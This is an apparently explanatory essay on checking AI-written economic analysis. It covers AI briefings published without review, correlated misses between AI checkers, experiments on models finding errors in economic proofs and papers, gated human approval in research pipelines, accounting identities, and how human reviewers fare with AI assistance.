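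Furman's site, Econvitals, puts the idea into practice. It opened to the public on 23 October 2026 and sends free briefings on the US economy, including notes on 14 indicators within minutes of each data release. According to its sign-up page, Claude writes nearly all of this and no person reviews it before publication. The main exception is Furman's occasional posts, which AI tools fact-check. Irwin mentions "some cross-checking" by OpenAI's Codex, but doesn't specify whether it covers the briefings, the code or both. According to EconoTimes' *Jason Furman Says Econvitals System Has More Than 500,000 Lines of Code* (2026), the system has more than 500,000 lines of code, which Furman says he has not examined.

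The site asks readers to report mistakes, but there seems to be no public record of its corrections and no independent audit. What exists is praise. Chinn (2026), in *EconVitals*, added the site to the links he gives his economics students. Irwin calls the briefings accurate without describing a check, and a former member of the council's staff, writing in Mint's *AI advising the White House?*, finds the material "reasonably good". So Furman's claim is untested. (Whether AI should replace staff economists is a separate dispute, which Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, and Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, cover from different sides.)

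Testing Furman's claim would take a fairly large audit. If economists checked 300 statements from the briefings and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, about one briefing in four would contain an error if each made 30 statements. The auditors would also have to check briefings written by people, because "better than any human" is a comparison. And they would need to define "if done properly" in advance, or Furman could attribute any error to improper use.

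### What can a program check?

An AI briefing from late November 2026 might say, "Inflation was 2.1% in the third quarter, close to the Federal Reserve's 2% target, because consumers held back." A program can look up the 2.1% in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's release, where it is the annual rate at which consumer prices rose during the quarter, and confirm that 2.1 is close to 2.

The sentence passes both checks but is still misleading. The Federal Reserve's target is for the change in those prices over a year, and the latest figure for that was 3.8%, for October. A program could catch this only if someone had already specified which measure to compare with the target. That is possible for a well-known case like this one, but nobody can write a rule for every comparison an economist might make.

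A claim that consumer spending caused a change in inflation is even harder to check, because no table shows what inflation would have been if consumers had spent more. A second language model can give an opinion on the claim, possibly a good one, but there is no official answer to compare it with. Such opinions may not resolve disagreements either, since reviews by other AI agents hardly brought the results in Gao and Xiao's experiment closer together.

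Ordinary programs can also rerun code and check sums, which is valuable because they don't share a language model's weaknesses. But rerunning code reproduces any mistake in it. This matters for Econvitals because, as EconoTimes reports, the site constructs some of its measures itself, including estimates of underlying inflation and unit labour costs. No agency publishes official values for these, so to check them, somebody has to read the code or write a second version from scratch. Reading all the code at 500 lines an hour would take 1,000 hours, so in practice AI would have to do most of any thorough check.

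### When the second checker has the same blind spots

As with two human reviewers, a second AI checker helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same ones, the figure is 10%, and the second checker is useless. In general, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ,

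share missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a moderate correlation between the errors two checkers miss removes much of the benefit of using both. If each misses 10% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. A less accurate second checker can therefore be the better choice. One that misses 40% of errors, but independently of the first, leaves 4% undetected.

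An economist could measure the correlation by planting 100 errors in a set of briefings and giving the briefings to both systems. If each system misses 10 errors, and 6 of those are the same, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.56. Nobody seems to have published such a test for economic briefings, and without one we can't say how much Codex adds to Claude.

The closest evidence is indirect. Nearly all of Gao and Xiao's Codex agents measured trading volume the same way, while their Claude Code agents were split, so a second Codex agent would rarely have flagged the first one's choice. A checker from another company would have flagged it more often, which gives some support to Furman's arrangement. But every company's models could easily share a misconception that is common in economic journalism.

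### Four economics papers with known errors

An experiment in economic theory comes closer to a direct test, because several systems looked for the same known errors. Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, had helped to identify or correct a mistake in each of four published papers. For *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), he uploaded the papers to Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro. He asked each system about each paper's key result and challenged its answer where necessary. This table shows whether the first answer identified the problem.

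| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | No | No | No |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | No | No | Yes |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | No | No | Yes |

The first paper, by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, is about asset bubbles, in which an asset costs more than its future dividends are worth today. In one proposition, Tirole claims that certain economies with low interest rates can have no equilibrium without a bubble. He argues in the proof that as dividend-paying assets become negligible in such an economy, the interest rate must settle at its long-run value. This is wrong because the interest rate could instead rise without limit while the capital stock shrinks to nothing. The error survived for about 40 years, although the paper has more than 2,000 citations.

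ChatGPT Pro first pointed out some gaps in rigour but called the result and its core logic correct. When Toda asked why one step of the proof followed from the other, it identified the gap between them, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Claude needed more challenges, and its attempted counterexample broke one of the proposition's assumptions. Gemini kept producing new defences of the proof until Toda uploaded the published correction. He also paid $50 to run the paper through Refine, a commercial checking service. Its initial report listed only minor issues, but after some prompting it also produced a counterexample, though without all the details.

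The proof in Kocherlakota's paper wrongly assumes that a sequence of numbers that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t), for example, swings between −1 and 1 forever, but ever more slowly, so that by t = 10,000 no jump is larger than about 0.005. ChatGPT Pro found the mistake from the first prompt, gave a similar counterexample and proved the original proposition in a way that Toda considers more elegant than his own published correction.

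Toda concludes that no AI model located a true error without substantial human guidance. That is right for Tirole's paper but too harsh for Kocherlakota's and for Toda's own paper with Stachurski. In both of those, ChatGPT Pro found faults in the proof straight away, although the first prompt named the proposition to check. The first prompt for Miao and Wang's paper included even more guidance. It asked whether the paper's economic model generates bubbles in the standard sense, defined that sense, and quoted the relevant passage. An economist who uploads a whole paper without suspecting where the error lies might get much less from the AI.

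Running all three systems would have caught three of the four errors, no more than ChatGPT Pro caught alone. Gemini missed all four and Claude missed three, so both would probably have missed Tirole's error, the one ChatGPT Pro missed, even if their misses were unrelated to ChatGPT Pro's. The result therefore doesn't prove that the systems' misses are correlated.

The results are harder to interpret because the models may have seen some of the corrections in training. Corrections or critiques of the other three papers came out in 2020, 2023 and 2025. The correction to Tirole's paper appeared in a journal only in May 2026, although a working paper had been online since July 2025. When Toda had ChatGPT Pro analyze that paper, he switched off web search and the system's memory of earlier conversations. Its counterexample differed from the published one, so the model probably constructed it.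 But on the first prompt, ChatGPT Pro succeeded only on papers whose problems had been public for a year or more, and it failed on Tirole's, which had the newest correction. This could be because it partly remembered the earlier corrections, or because Tirole's error is the hardest to find.

Toda's experiment included no correct proofs, so a system that found fault with every proof would have scored four out of four, yet been useless to an editor. He also raised only valid objections, so we don't know whether the models would have agreed as readily with invalid ones. If they would, their agreement after a challenge is little help to a reviewer who isn't already sure of the answer.

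He thinks a competent person working with a leading model would probably do better than a typical referee. He says none of the ten reviewers and advisers who assessed his paper with Stachurski at various journals seemed to have read the proof. His view is plausible, but the four papers can't show it, because referees had missed something in all of them. A fair comparison would also need papers in which referees caught the error before publication.

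### How many errors does an AI checker miss?

A larger study, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), covers papers from another field, machine learning. Its checker uses two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5. The first looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. The second re-examines each reported mistake and removes false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal.

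To measure precision, the share of flags that are real mistakes, the researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers. They confirmed 263, or 83%. The other 53 were false alarms that the second copy of GPT-5 had let through. To measure recall, the share of real mistakes that the checker finds, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics, at 67%, and worst on wrong cross-references, at 54%.

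If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the checker would have found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper and missed another 2.6. The second copy of GPT-5 can't reduce the number of misses, because it looks only at what the first has flagged. A second full search, also with a recall of 60%, would cut the share of mistakes missed from 40% to 16% if the two searches' misses were independent, but only to 28% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

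The checker was less reliable at telling serious mistakes from trivial ones. The researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader. The checker had marked only 62 of those 86 as substantive, so an editor who read only the flags marked as substantive would have missed more than a quarter of them. The checker's suggested corrections were right for 76% of the mistakes it identified.

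These are useful results for a tool that costs little to run. However, the researchers did the human checking themselves, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers also excluded questions of judgement, such as whether an experiment was well designed. In economics, such questions include whether a briefing uses the right inflation measure, and the 83% precision figure does not measure how well the tool would handle them.

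In one case, the checker caught an error using information that was not in the text. A paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs, when it was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from its training. That is impressive, but the same kind of recall produces wrong GDP figures, so a fact-checking agent should look such figures up.

### Human approval at fixed points

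If AI checkers are useful but can't guarantee a result, one solution is to let them raise objections and leave the decisions to a person. In *pAI-Econ-claude*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) designed such a system for developing economic theory. AI agents take an idea through a fixed series of stages, from the initial puzzle to a draft paper, and save a record of each. At nine points, another agent, called a gate, looks for a particular kind of fault, such as a false claim about how a market works or a gap in a proof.

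Zhu and colleagues argue that a gate "may diagnose and may not certify", because it is a language model and prone to the faults it looks for. They did not measure this. In their system, a pass means only that the gate found no fault of the kind it checks for. If it finds one, work stops until the researcher decides whether to go back, edit the draft, overrule the gate with a written reason or abandon the project.

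The researcher also has to review the work at six scheduled points, regardless of the gates' results. Zhu and colleagues placed these where a mistake would be hard to undo. The strictest review comes when the researcher chooses the equilibrium concept, which defines what counts as a stable outcome in the model. Every later proposition and proof depends on that choice, whereas an exaggerated sentence in the conclusion is easy to correct at any time.

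When four agents with different roles propose how to model the puzzle, the system passes their disagreements to the researcher instead of taking a vote. That makes sense if the agents run on the same model, since three of them might agree because they made the same mistake.

Zhu and colleagues gave the same five tasks to this system and to an ordinary AI assistant running on the same version of Claude. A human economist and an AI model rated the papers without knowing which system had produced each one. They scored the severity of faults from 0 to 3, where lower is better, and usefulness from 1 to 5.

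| Task | Preferred paper | Faults, gated / ordinary | Usefulness, gated / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital in China | Ordinary | 1.8 / 1.4 | 2.5 / 3.0 |
| Drug procurement | Gated | 1.2 / 1.8 | 3.0 / 2.5 |
| Nutrition and the macroeconomy | Gated | 1.1 / 1.5 | 3.0 / 2.5 |
| Nutrition labels | Gated | 0.7 / 1.4 | 4.0 / 2.5 |
| Farming and food systems | Gated | 1.0 / 1.8 | 3.0 / 2.5 |
| Average | – | 1.16 / 1.58 | 3.1 / 2.6 |

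The clearest gain was in the task on nutrition labels, where the prompt falsely described the US candy market as a monopoly. The ordinary assistant accepted this and built a monopoly model. In the gated system, a fact-checking agent rejected the premise, and the researcher agreed to switch to a model with two competing firms. In the new model, only a third of the labels' effect on healthy purchases remained once the firms could change their prices. A later gate found that a proposition about who gains from simpler labels was false, and the system rewrote it.

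The former council staff member writing in Mint argues that "AI models tend not to call out bad ideas". The candy example supports this for the ordinary assistant, but the same model rejected the false premise when instructed to check it. So two agents running on one model don't necessarily make the same mistakes if they have different jobs. The test was favourable, though, because Zhu and colleagues planted the false premise to see whether this particular check would catch it.

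Some other gains came from calculation. In the task on nutrition and the macroeconomy, subsidies at first appeared to work better than cash transfers. A numerical check traced this to a solver that had stopped at a point that wasn't the optimum. With the error fixed, transfers worked better.

The gated system did worse than the ordinary assistant on the human capital task. The ordinary assistant's model included school quality, credit constraints and barriers to migration, while the gated system reduced the problem to a simple threshold. Several checks flagged relevant risks, but the gated system's paper still contained an inconsistent threshold and an inadequately supported claim about welfare. Zhu and colleagues initially preferred this more polished paper. A reader who knew it had passed through nine gates might well have trusted it more than the ordinary assistant's better paper.

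Winning four tasks out of five is also weak evidence, since a system with no real advantage would do at least that well 19% of the time. The human evaluator knew the researchers but didn't know which system had written which paper. The gated system received more expert help, and that help may explain as much of the improvement as the gates do. It also used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the researchers' AI usage allowance as the ordinary assistant, and nobody has tested whether spending the same amount on an economist's time would have produced better papers.

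## Why does a reviewer need economic theory to judge whether a result is plausible?

A fact-checking program compares a figure with its source, but it can't check a forecast for next year this way because the official figure doesn't exist yet. A reviewer can still judge whether the forecast is plausible, but needs economics to tell whether the numbers fit together, whether they follow the usual patterns, and whether people would really behave as the forecast implies.

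Suppose an AI agent drafts this forecast for an invented country. The spending shares add up to more than 100% because the country imports more than it exports.

| Item | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|
| GDP growth, adjusted for inflation | 3.0% |
| Household consumption (68% of GDP) | up 2.0% |
| Investment (18% of GDP) | up 3.0% |
| Government purchases (17% of GDP) | up 1.0% |
| Net trade | takes 0.1 points off growth |
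| Government debt | falls from 100% to 97% of GDP |
| Average interest rate on the debt | 4% |
| GDP growth including inflation | 5% |
| Primary deficit (the deficit before interest) | 2% of GDP |
| Unemployment rate | rises from 4% to 5% |

The agent adds a summary: "Growth will remain at its trend rate of 3%, allowing the government to reduce its debt as the labour market cools." The summary reads well, and none of the figures looks strange on its own. But the growth and debt figures can't be right as they stand, and the rise in unemployment needs an explanation.

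### What has to add up

GDP is by definition the sum of its spending components, so GDP growth is the sum of their contributions. Each contribution is the component's growth multiplied by its share of GDP:

0.68 × 2.0 + 0.18 × 3.0 + 0.17 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 1.97

The headline figure is a full point higher, and rounding explains less than 0.2 points of the gap. The identity shows that there is an error but not where it is. The headline may be wrong, or the agent may have understated consumption, which would have to grow by 3.5% to close the gap. The table may also omit a line. If "investment" excludes changes in firms' inventories, those changes would have to add a whole point to growth, and a forecast that depends on them should list them.

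The debt forecast breaks another identity. A government's debt at the end of a year equals its debt a year earlier, plus the interest on it, plus the primary deficit. Dividing by GDP gives

b(t) = b(t−1) × (1 + i)/(1 + g) + p(t)

where b is debt as a share of GDP, i is the average interest rate on the debt, g is GDP growth including inflation, and p is the primary deficit as a share of GDP. With the agent's own assumptions,

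100 × 1.04/1.05 + 2 ≈ 101

so the debt ratio should rise by about one point instead of falling by three. If the agent had subtracted the primary deficit instead of adding it, it would have got 97.05, so the reviewer should first look for a wrong sign in the code. There is an innocent possibility too. The formula leaves out transactions such as privatizations, which can raise money to repay debt without reducing the deficit. Here they would have to raise about 4% of GDP.

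The formula implies that, at these interest and growth rates, a country that owes 100% of GDP can run a primary deficit of up to 0.95% of GDP without its debt ratio rising. A reviewer who knows this can quickly see that a primary deficit of 2% of GDP is inconsistent with a falling debt ratio.

The two mistakes also interact. If growth is 3.0% after inflation and 5% including it, prices are rising by about 1.9%. If growth after inflation is really 1.97%, the same price rise puts growth including inflation at only about 3.95%. The debt ratio then reaches 102%, which makes the agent's figure five percentage points too low.

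A program can apply these formulas to every table once an economist has decided which identities apply and checked that each table's definitions fit them.

But a forecast can satisfy every identity and still be absurd. If consumption grew by 10% and investment fell by 21.5%, the components would add up to exactly 3.0%.

### What usually happens

Consumption and investment normally rise and fall together, but no definition requires it. This is an empirical regularity, a pattern that has held in most past data. A forecast that departs from such a pattern may be wrong, or it may correctly describe an unusual year.

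The regularity that matters for the unemployment forecast is Okun's law, the usual inverse relation between GDP growth and changes in the unemployment rate. The Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026) estimates it from US data for 1948 to mid-2022. For each additional percentage point of annualized growth in a quarter, the unemployment rate was typically 0.067 points lower, which adds up to 0.27 points over a year.

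If the invented country behaves like the United States, a one-point rise in unemployment over a year would usually require growth about 3.7 points below trend in every quarter. If trend growth is 3%, the economy would have to be shrinking. Correcting the headline growth rate to 1.97% explains only part of the rise, because growth one point below trend would usually raise unemployment by about 0.3 points. Trend growth is also an estimate. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) put it at 1.7% for the US, where 3% growth would therefore normally go with falling unemployment.

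Still, a reviewer who rejected every forecast that broke Okun's law would have rejected one that accurately described recent US history. Between mid-2022 and the third quarter of 2025, growth was mostly robust while unemployment was flat or rising. Faster growth even coincided with slightly larger increases in unemployment, the opposite of Okun's law. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Unprecedented ‘Jobless Boom’ Tests Limits of US GDP Expansion* (2026) reported that forecasters expected growth of 2.7% for 2025, a year in which employment had barely increased.

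Most of the puzzle disappeared when the Cleveland Fed study used a version of the law that included growth and changes in unemployment from the two previous quarters. Firms take time to hire and dismiss people, so unemployment also depends on earlier growth. The recent errors of this version were small by historical standards. Waiting for revised data would probably not have resolved the conflict, because statisticians had later lowered only about one in ten of their first estimates of average productivity growth over such long periods.

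When a result breaks a regularity, the reviewer should therefore ask why, and an identity can make the question more precise. Output equals the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. If unemployment rises from 4% to 5% and the labour force doesn't change, employment falls by about 1%, so output per worker has to rise by about 4% for GDP to grow by 3%. That would be extraordinary, given that US output per hour grew by an average of 2.3% a year in the six years or so to the third quarter of 2025. But if the labour force grows by 2%, perhaps because of immigration, output per worker has to rise by only about 2%, and the forecast is ordinary. The reviewer should ask the agent which of these it assumed, then compare the answer with population and productivity data.

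### Would people behave the same way?

The hardest check concerns cause and effect. Suppose the forecast includes a new policy, an annual tax rebate worth 1% of GDP. The country has paid several one-off rebates, and households spent a quarter of each one. The agent therefore assumes the new rebate will add 0.25% of GDP to consumption.

Households that expect a rebate every year may behave differently, because it raises their income permanently. If they spend 80% of it, consumption rises by 0.8% of GDP and the forecast for consumption growth should be about 2.8% instead of 2.0%. Or they might save more than before if they expect other taxes to rise to pay for it. The agent may therefore be wrong about this rebate even if it measured the effect of past ones perfectly.

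This is an example of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a change in policy can alter the statistical relationships that economists estimated under the old policy. In the standard example, unemployment was often low in past data when inflation was high, which suggested that policymakers could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But if a central bank deliberately keeps inflation high, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the benefit for unemployment fades.

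A good forecasting record doesn't answer the critique. A model can predict consumption accurately for 20 years because tax policy follows the same pattern throughout, then fail as soon as the government abandons it.

The critique matters more for larger policy changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) proposes a method for choosing policies based on their estimated effects, and accepts that the critique limits this method too. It also cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that a small enough departure from past practice is fairly safe, because the public would take a long time to notice that policy had changed. On this view, a reviewer can mostly trust past relationships when the interest rate is held a quarter of a point above its usual path for six months, but should trust them much less when the central bank adopts a new inflation target.

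A broken identity shows that a result is wrong, but causal reasoning rarely settles the question, because theory often supports effects in both directions. In the rebate example, the reviewer can use causal reasoning to see that the 0.25 is doubtful and that the result depends on what households expect, but not to find the right number.

### Why more data can't replace theory

When a policy or shock has no close precedent, past cases don't show what its effect would be. More data on one-off rebates would give the agent a more precise estimate of the wrong effect.

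Economists also need theory to check some simulation results. *Economic World Model* (2026) describes a framework that simulates how households and other economic actors behave and react to one another. The researchers can compare its forecasts with what happened. For experiments with policies that nobody has tried, they have no outcome to compare, so they use economic theory to judge whether the effects spread through plausible mechanisms.

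A simulation can match past data well and still have this gap. In an abstract for the American Economic Association's *Large Language Models in Macroeconomics* session in January 2027, Kazinnik and Sinclair describe AI agents that play the members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee. In a back-test of 215 meetings since 2000, the simulation came within 0.25 percentage points of the actual rate 93% of the time. But the committee usually moves its rate by a quarter of a point or not at all, so a forecast of no change would also have come that close at most meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair also use the simulation to study how political pressure would affect the committee's decisions, and they find that it increases dissent. That result is plausible, but a record of matching actual decisions can't confirm it.

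Theory can also help when there is too little data. Chib, Tan and Zhang (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to forecast the economy. The training data combined real data with millions of artificial economic histories generated from a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives the behaviour of the economy from the decisions of households and firms. The transformer's forecasts matched or beat those of a standard statistical model, and the advantage was greatest when the training mix relied heavily on theory. However, a forecaster trained this way also learns any errors in the theory.

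Some evidence suggests that new cases do not always require explicit theory. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across a wide range of social science experiments, including unpublished ones it was unlikely to have memorized. In many cases it did better than human experts. Other researchers found that language models could predict the results of economic field experiments, though less reliably on topics such as gender and ethnicity. So a model can learn a good deal about human behaviour from text. But these experiments mostly change circumstances for a limited number of people, whereas a new tax regime changes them for everyone and also changes prices and wages.

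### How well do language models reason about economics?

In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, a BIS bulletin, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) gave GPT-4 a well-known logic puzzle. Cheryl gives two friends a list of ten possible dates for her birthday, then tells one the month and the other the day. Each friend can work out the date only from what the other claims to know or not know. GPT-4 solved the original version in all three trials, with a different and fluent explanation each time. When the researchers changed the names and months but kept the logic, its reasoning failed in all three trials. It referred to May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle. In one of these trials it still gave the right date, but without a valid argument.

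In the bulletin, Perez-Cruz and Shin recommended caution in using language models for economic analysis that requires rigorous reasoning. Their evidence, six runs with one model, is now mainly of historical interest, and they note in an online annex that they did not explore whether better prompts would have helped. Current models can do much harder things, such as finding counterexamples to published economic theorems, as ChatGPT Pro did for Toda. But the bulletin raised the question of whether a model reasons from the case it is given or from a similar, more familiar one, and that question still matters.

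*EconCausal* tests this with real economic studies. In one task, the researchers gave 19 models the result of one study and asked them to predict the result of a comparable study in a different setting. The possible answers were a positive, negative, mixed or no significant effect. In 291 of the 415 pairs of studies, both had the same type of result, so copying the first study's answer would have scored 70%. The models averaged 75%. In the other 124 pairs, where the results differed, the models were right only 44% of the time and gave the first study's answer just as often. When the researchers removed the first study from the prompt, accuracy on these pairs rose to 56%.

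When someone gives an AI agent a folder of research before asking about a policy, a sound study of a minimum wage increase in one country can worsen the agent's answer about another country.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 81% of the pairs with different results, so the weakness is not inherent in language models. People also find these pairs hard. Three economists who answered ten questions per task scored 47% on them, compared with 36% for the commercial models on the same questions. That sample is too small to show that economists are better. The economists did much worse than the models on another task, in which the researchers falsified the first study's result without saying so.

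Reviewers should perhaps worry more that, across all the tasks, the models correctly predicted only 19% of the findings of no significant effect, compared with 78% of the positive effects. Published studies usually report an effect, so guessing that there is one will often be correct in a test like this. But a finance ministry often needs to know whether a policy would have any effect, and a model that nearly always predicts one is a poor guide to that.

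Some economic questions also divide people politically. From the same collection, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, selected 1,056 effects on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. Commercial models were correct on 61% of these, compared with 75% of the rest. Across all 20 models, average accuracy was 70% when the evidence supported the interventionist expectation and 60% when it supported the free-market one. The gap was largest in healthcare, at 20 percentage points, and almost absent in trade. Two Claude models were slightly more accurate when the evidence supported the free-market expectation.

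Lee and colleagues interpret this as ideological bias, but the models may partly be following the published record. Of the studies that supported one side or the other, 58% supported the interventionist expectation, and so did about 60% of the models' answers. A forecaster who knew only that share and guessed accordingly would also be more accurate on the interventionist side. Whatever the cause, a reviewer should be especially careful with an AI system's answer on a contested policy. Asking the system to argue for the opposite result is an easy precaution.

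*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* gives the clearest example of a model breaking an economic identity. Researchers at the Bank of England had GPT-3.5, an older model, answer an inflation survey in the role of British households. The prompts gave recent price increases for food, energy and everything else. Overall inflation is approximately the average of these increases, weighted by each category's share of household spending. The researchers changed one price increase at a time and measured how much the model's answer changed.

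| Component | Share of spending | Rise in the answer per extra point of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Energy | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.60 |

If every price rose one point faster, overall inflation would be one point higher, but the model's responses add up to 1.6 points. It also largely ignored inflation in "everything else" between zero and 2%, and its answers did not rise consistently when food inflation became extreme. The researchers concluded that it lacked a consistent model of consumer price inflation. Part of the overreaction may be accurate imitation of real households, which also pay too much attention to food prices, and a newer model might do better. But a reviewer can test any forecasting system the same way, by raising one input by a point and checking whether the output moves by an amount that makes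 economic sense.

In two further studies, researchers tried to supply the missing economics. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, adapted a language model to predict which of China's flexible workers would enrol in a pension. They found that the improvement came mainly from training on filtered examples and from giving the model the pension rules and statistical estimates of how personal characteristics affect enrolment, so much of it depended on economists' knowledge. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, placed a language model inside six simulated economies. The model chose a policy, received the economy's next state, and chose again, so the researchers could judge its decisions by their simulated consequences, which is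 a stricter test than reading its explanation. However, the test relies on one family of theories, and a policy that works in a DSGE simulation may not work in a real economy.

### When theory rejects the right answer

The inflation of 2021 is the strongest case against relying on theory. In a survey that May, the median forecast of 36 private forecasters for US core inflation in 2021 was 2.3%. As a group, they put the chance of more than 4% at one in 200. None of the 18 members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee expected more than 2.5%. According to Financial Advisor's *Why Did Almost Nobody See Inflation Coming?* (2022), core inflation was on course to be 4.5%.

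If an AI system had forecast inflation of 4.5% in May 2021, a well-trained reviewer would have had good reasons to reject the figure. Supply disruptions usually pass, the public's long-term inflation expectations seemed stable, and inflation had been low for a decade. Nearly every other forecaster also disagreed with it. The minutes would have recorded the rejection as a successful check, even though the reviewer had replaced the best available forecast with a bad one.

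This misjudgement reflects a systematic bias: reviewers who use theory to decide what looks odd will examine surprising results closely and accept conventional ones with little scrutiny, so their mistakes will tend to favour the consensus. Yet surprising results that turn out to be right are the most valuable ones a forecasting system can produce. If 80 of 100 surprising AI results are wrong and 20 are right, a reviewer who rejects 90% of the wrong ones and half of the right ones stops 72 errors but loses 10 correct warnings. If losing a warning does more than about seven times as much harm as publishing an error, the institution would be better off without the reviewer. For a large inflation shock, the ratio could plausibly be that high.

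One reply is that theory wasn't wrong about the direction of inflation in 2021. In *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge*, Koch and Noureldin (2023) studied the IMF's forecast errors for core inflation. They concluded that demand had recovered faster than expected and put extra strain on supply chains, that consumers had switched from services to goods, and that employers in some countries had struggled to fill vacancies. Economics textbooks give all of these as reasons for prices to rise. Forecasters also knew about the large spending packages that governments had announced in 2020.

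This reply is only partly convincing, because it is easy to choose the right theory once the outcome is known. In early 2021 an economist could use respectable theory to argue for either a temporary or a lasting rise in inflation. The evidence on the spending packages is also weak. Advanced economies with larger packages tended to have larger forecast errors, but Australia, Canada, the UK and the US account for most of that pattern. Koch and Noureldin think that forecasters' main mistake was to underestimate the limits on supply, which were hard to see in the data at the time.

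In their later paper, *How we missed the inflation surge*, Koch and Noureldin (2024) found a failure that is easier to correct: the IMF's forecasts changed too slowly as new data arrived. A forecast of low inflation was defensible in early 2021, but keeping it for several more quarters was less defensible. Faster revision could have helped, as could better theory.

Reviewers would also be wrong to simply believe alarming forecasts. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve's median projection for core inflation at the end of that year was 3.9%, and the outcome was 3.2%, according to Addis Fortune's *Why Have Inflation Forecasts Been So Wrong?*. A reviewer who had learned from 2021 to always favour the higher forecast would have overestimated inflation. An AI system might not have warned of the 2021 surge either, since the BIS's forecasting model, given data up to March, also missed it. The European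 Central Bank's model did give useful warnings in 2025, so reviewers now have to judge such warnings in practice.

### Using theory without trusting it too much

A reviewer can reduce the risk by writing down which piece of economics an objection relies on. "This looks too high" could mean that the components don't add up, that the forecast breaks Okun's law, or that the reviewer expects inflation to return to target. Only the first, a broken accounting identity, justifies sending the table back without further evidence. The third assumes that inflation expectations are stable, which may not hold. If the reviewer writes that assumption down, a colleague can ask how the reviewer would know if it had failed.

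Next, the reviewer should ask what would have to be true for the surprising result to be right, and look for evidence of it. For inflation to reach 4.5% in 2021, demand would have had to exceed what firms could supply. A reviewer could have compared vacancies with unemployment, goods prices with services prices, and the size of the spending packages with the estimated shortfall in demand. These data were imperfect and might not have justified a forecast of 4.5%, but they would have made it hard to defend a one-in-200 chance of inflation above 4%. When the evidence is mixed, the reviewer can keep the consensus forecast as the main case and publish the AI result as a risk, so that decision-makers see the warning.

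A reviewer who overrides a result should record the override and the reason, so that someone can score it later like any staff adjustment to a forecast. Grouping overrides by reason helps show which arguments improve accuracy. Suppose that over several years a reviewer's overrides based on Okun's law cut the average error from 0.6 to 0.4 percentage points, while those based on stable inflation expectations raised it from 0.5 to 0.8. The reviewer should keep using the first argument and demand more evidence before using the second, although with only a handful of cases the difference could be luck. The record should also include results that the reviewer doubted but let through, because these show whether the doubts were justified.

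Overrides based on the Lucas critique are the hardest to score. If the reviewer's objection persuades the government to drop the permanent tax rebate, nobody will learn how households would have used it. If the government goes ahead, other events will also affect consumption, so the rebate's effect will be hard to isolate. The reviewer can make the objection easier to test by predicting early outcomes, such as how much of the first payment households spend and how many say in a survey that they expect another one next year.

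## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors, and how do they learn to?

A reviewer who knows the relevant economics can still overlook an error, trust the software too much or run out of time. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). The teams checked published studies, so most of the mistakes they looked for were human ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how AI affects people's ability to find errors than of how well they catch errors made by AI.

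At seven events between February and November 2024, each team received an article from a leading journal in economics, political science or psychology, along with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks, which are extra calculations that test whether a finding is credible. The organizers had chosen studies with coding errors that they knew about but that nobody had made public.

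Of the 103 teams, 33 worked without AI and 35 could use ChatGPT as they liked. The other 35, the "AI-led" teams, had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, the code or the data themselves.

| Result | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
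| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
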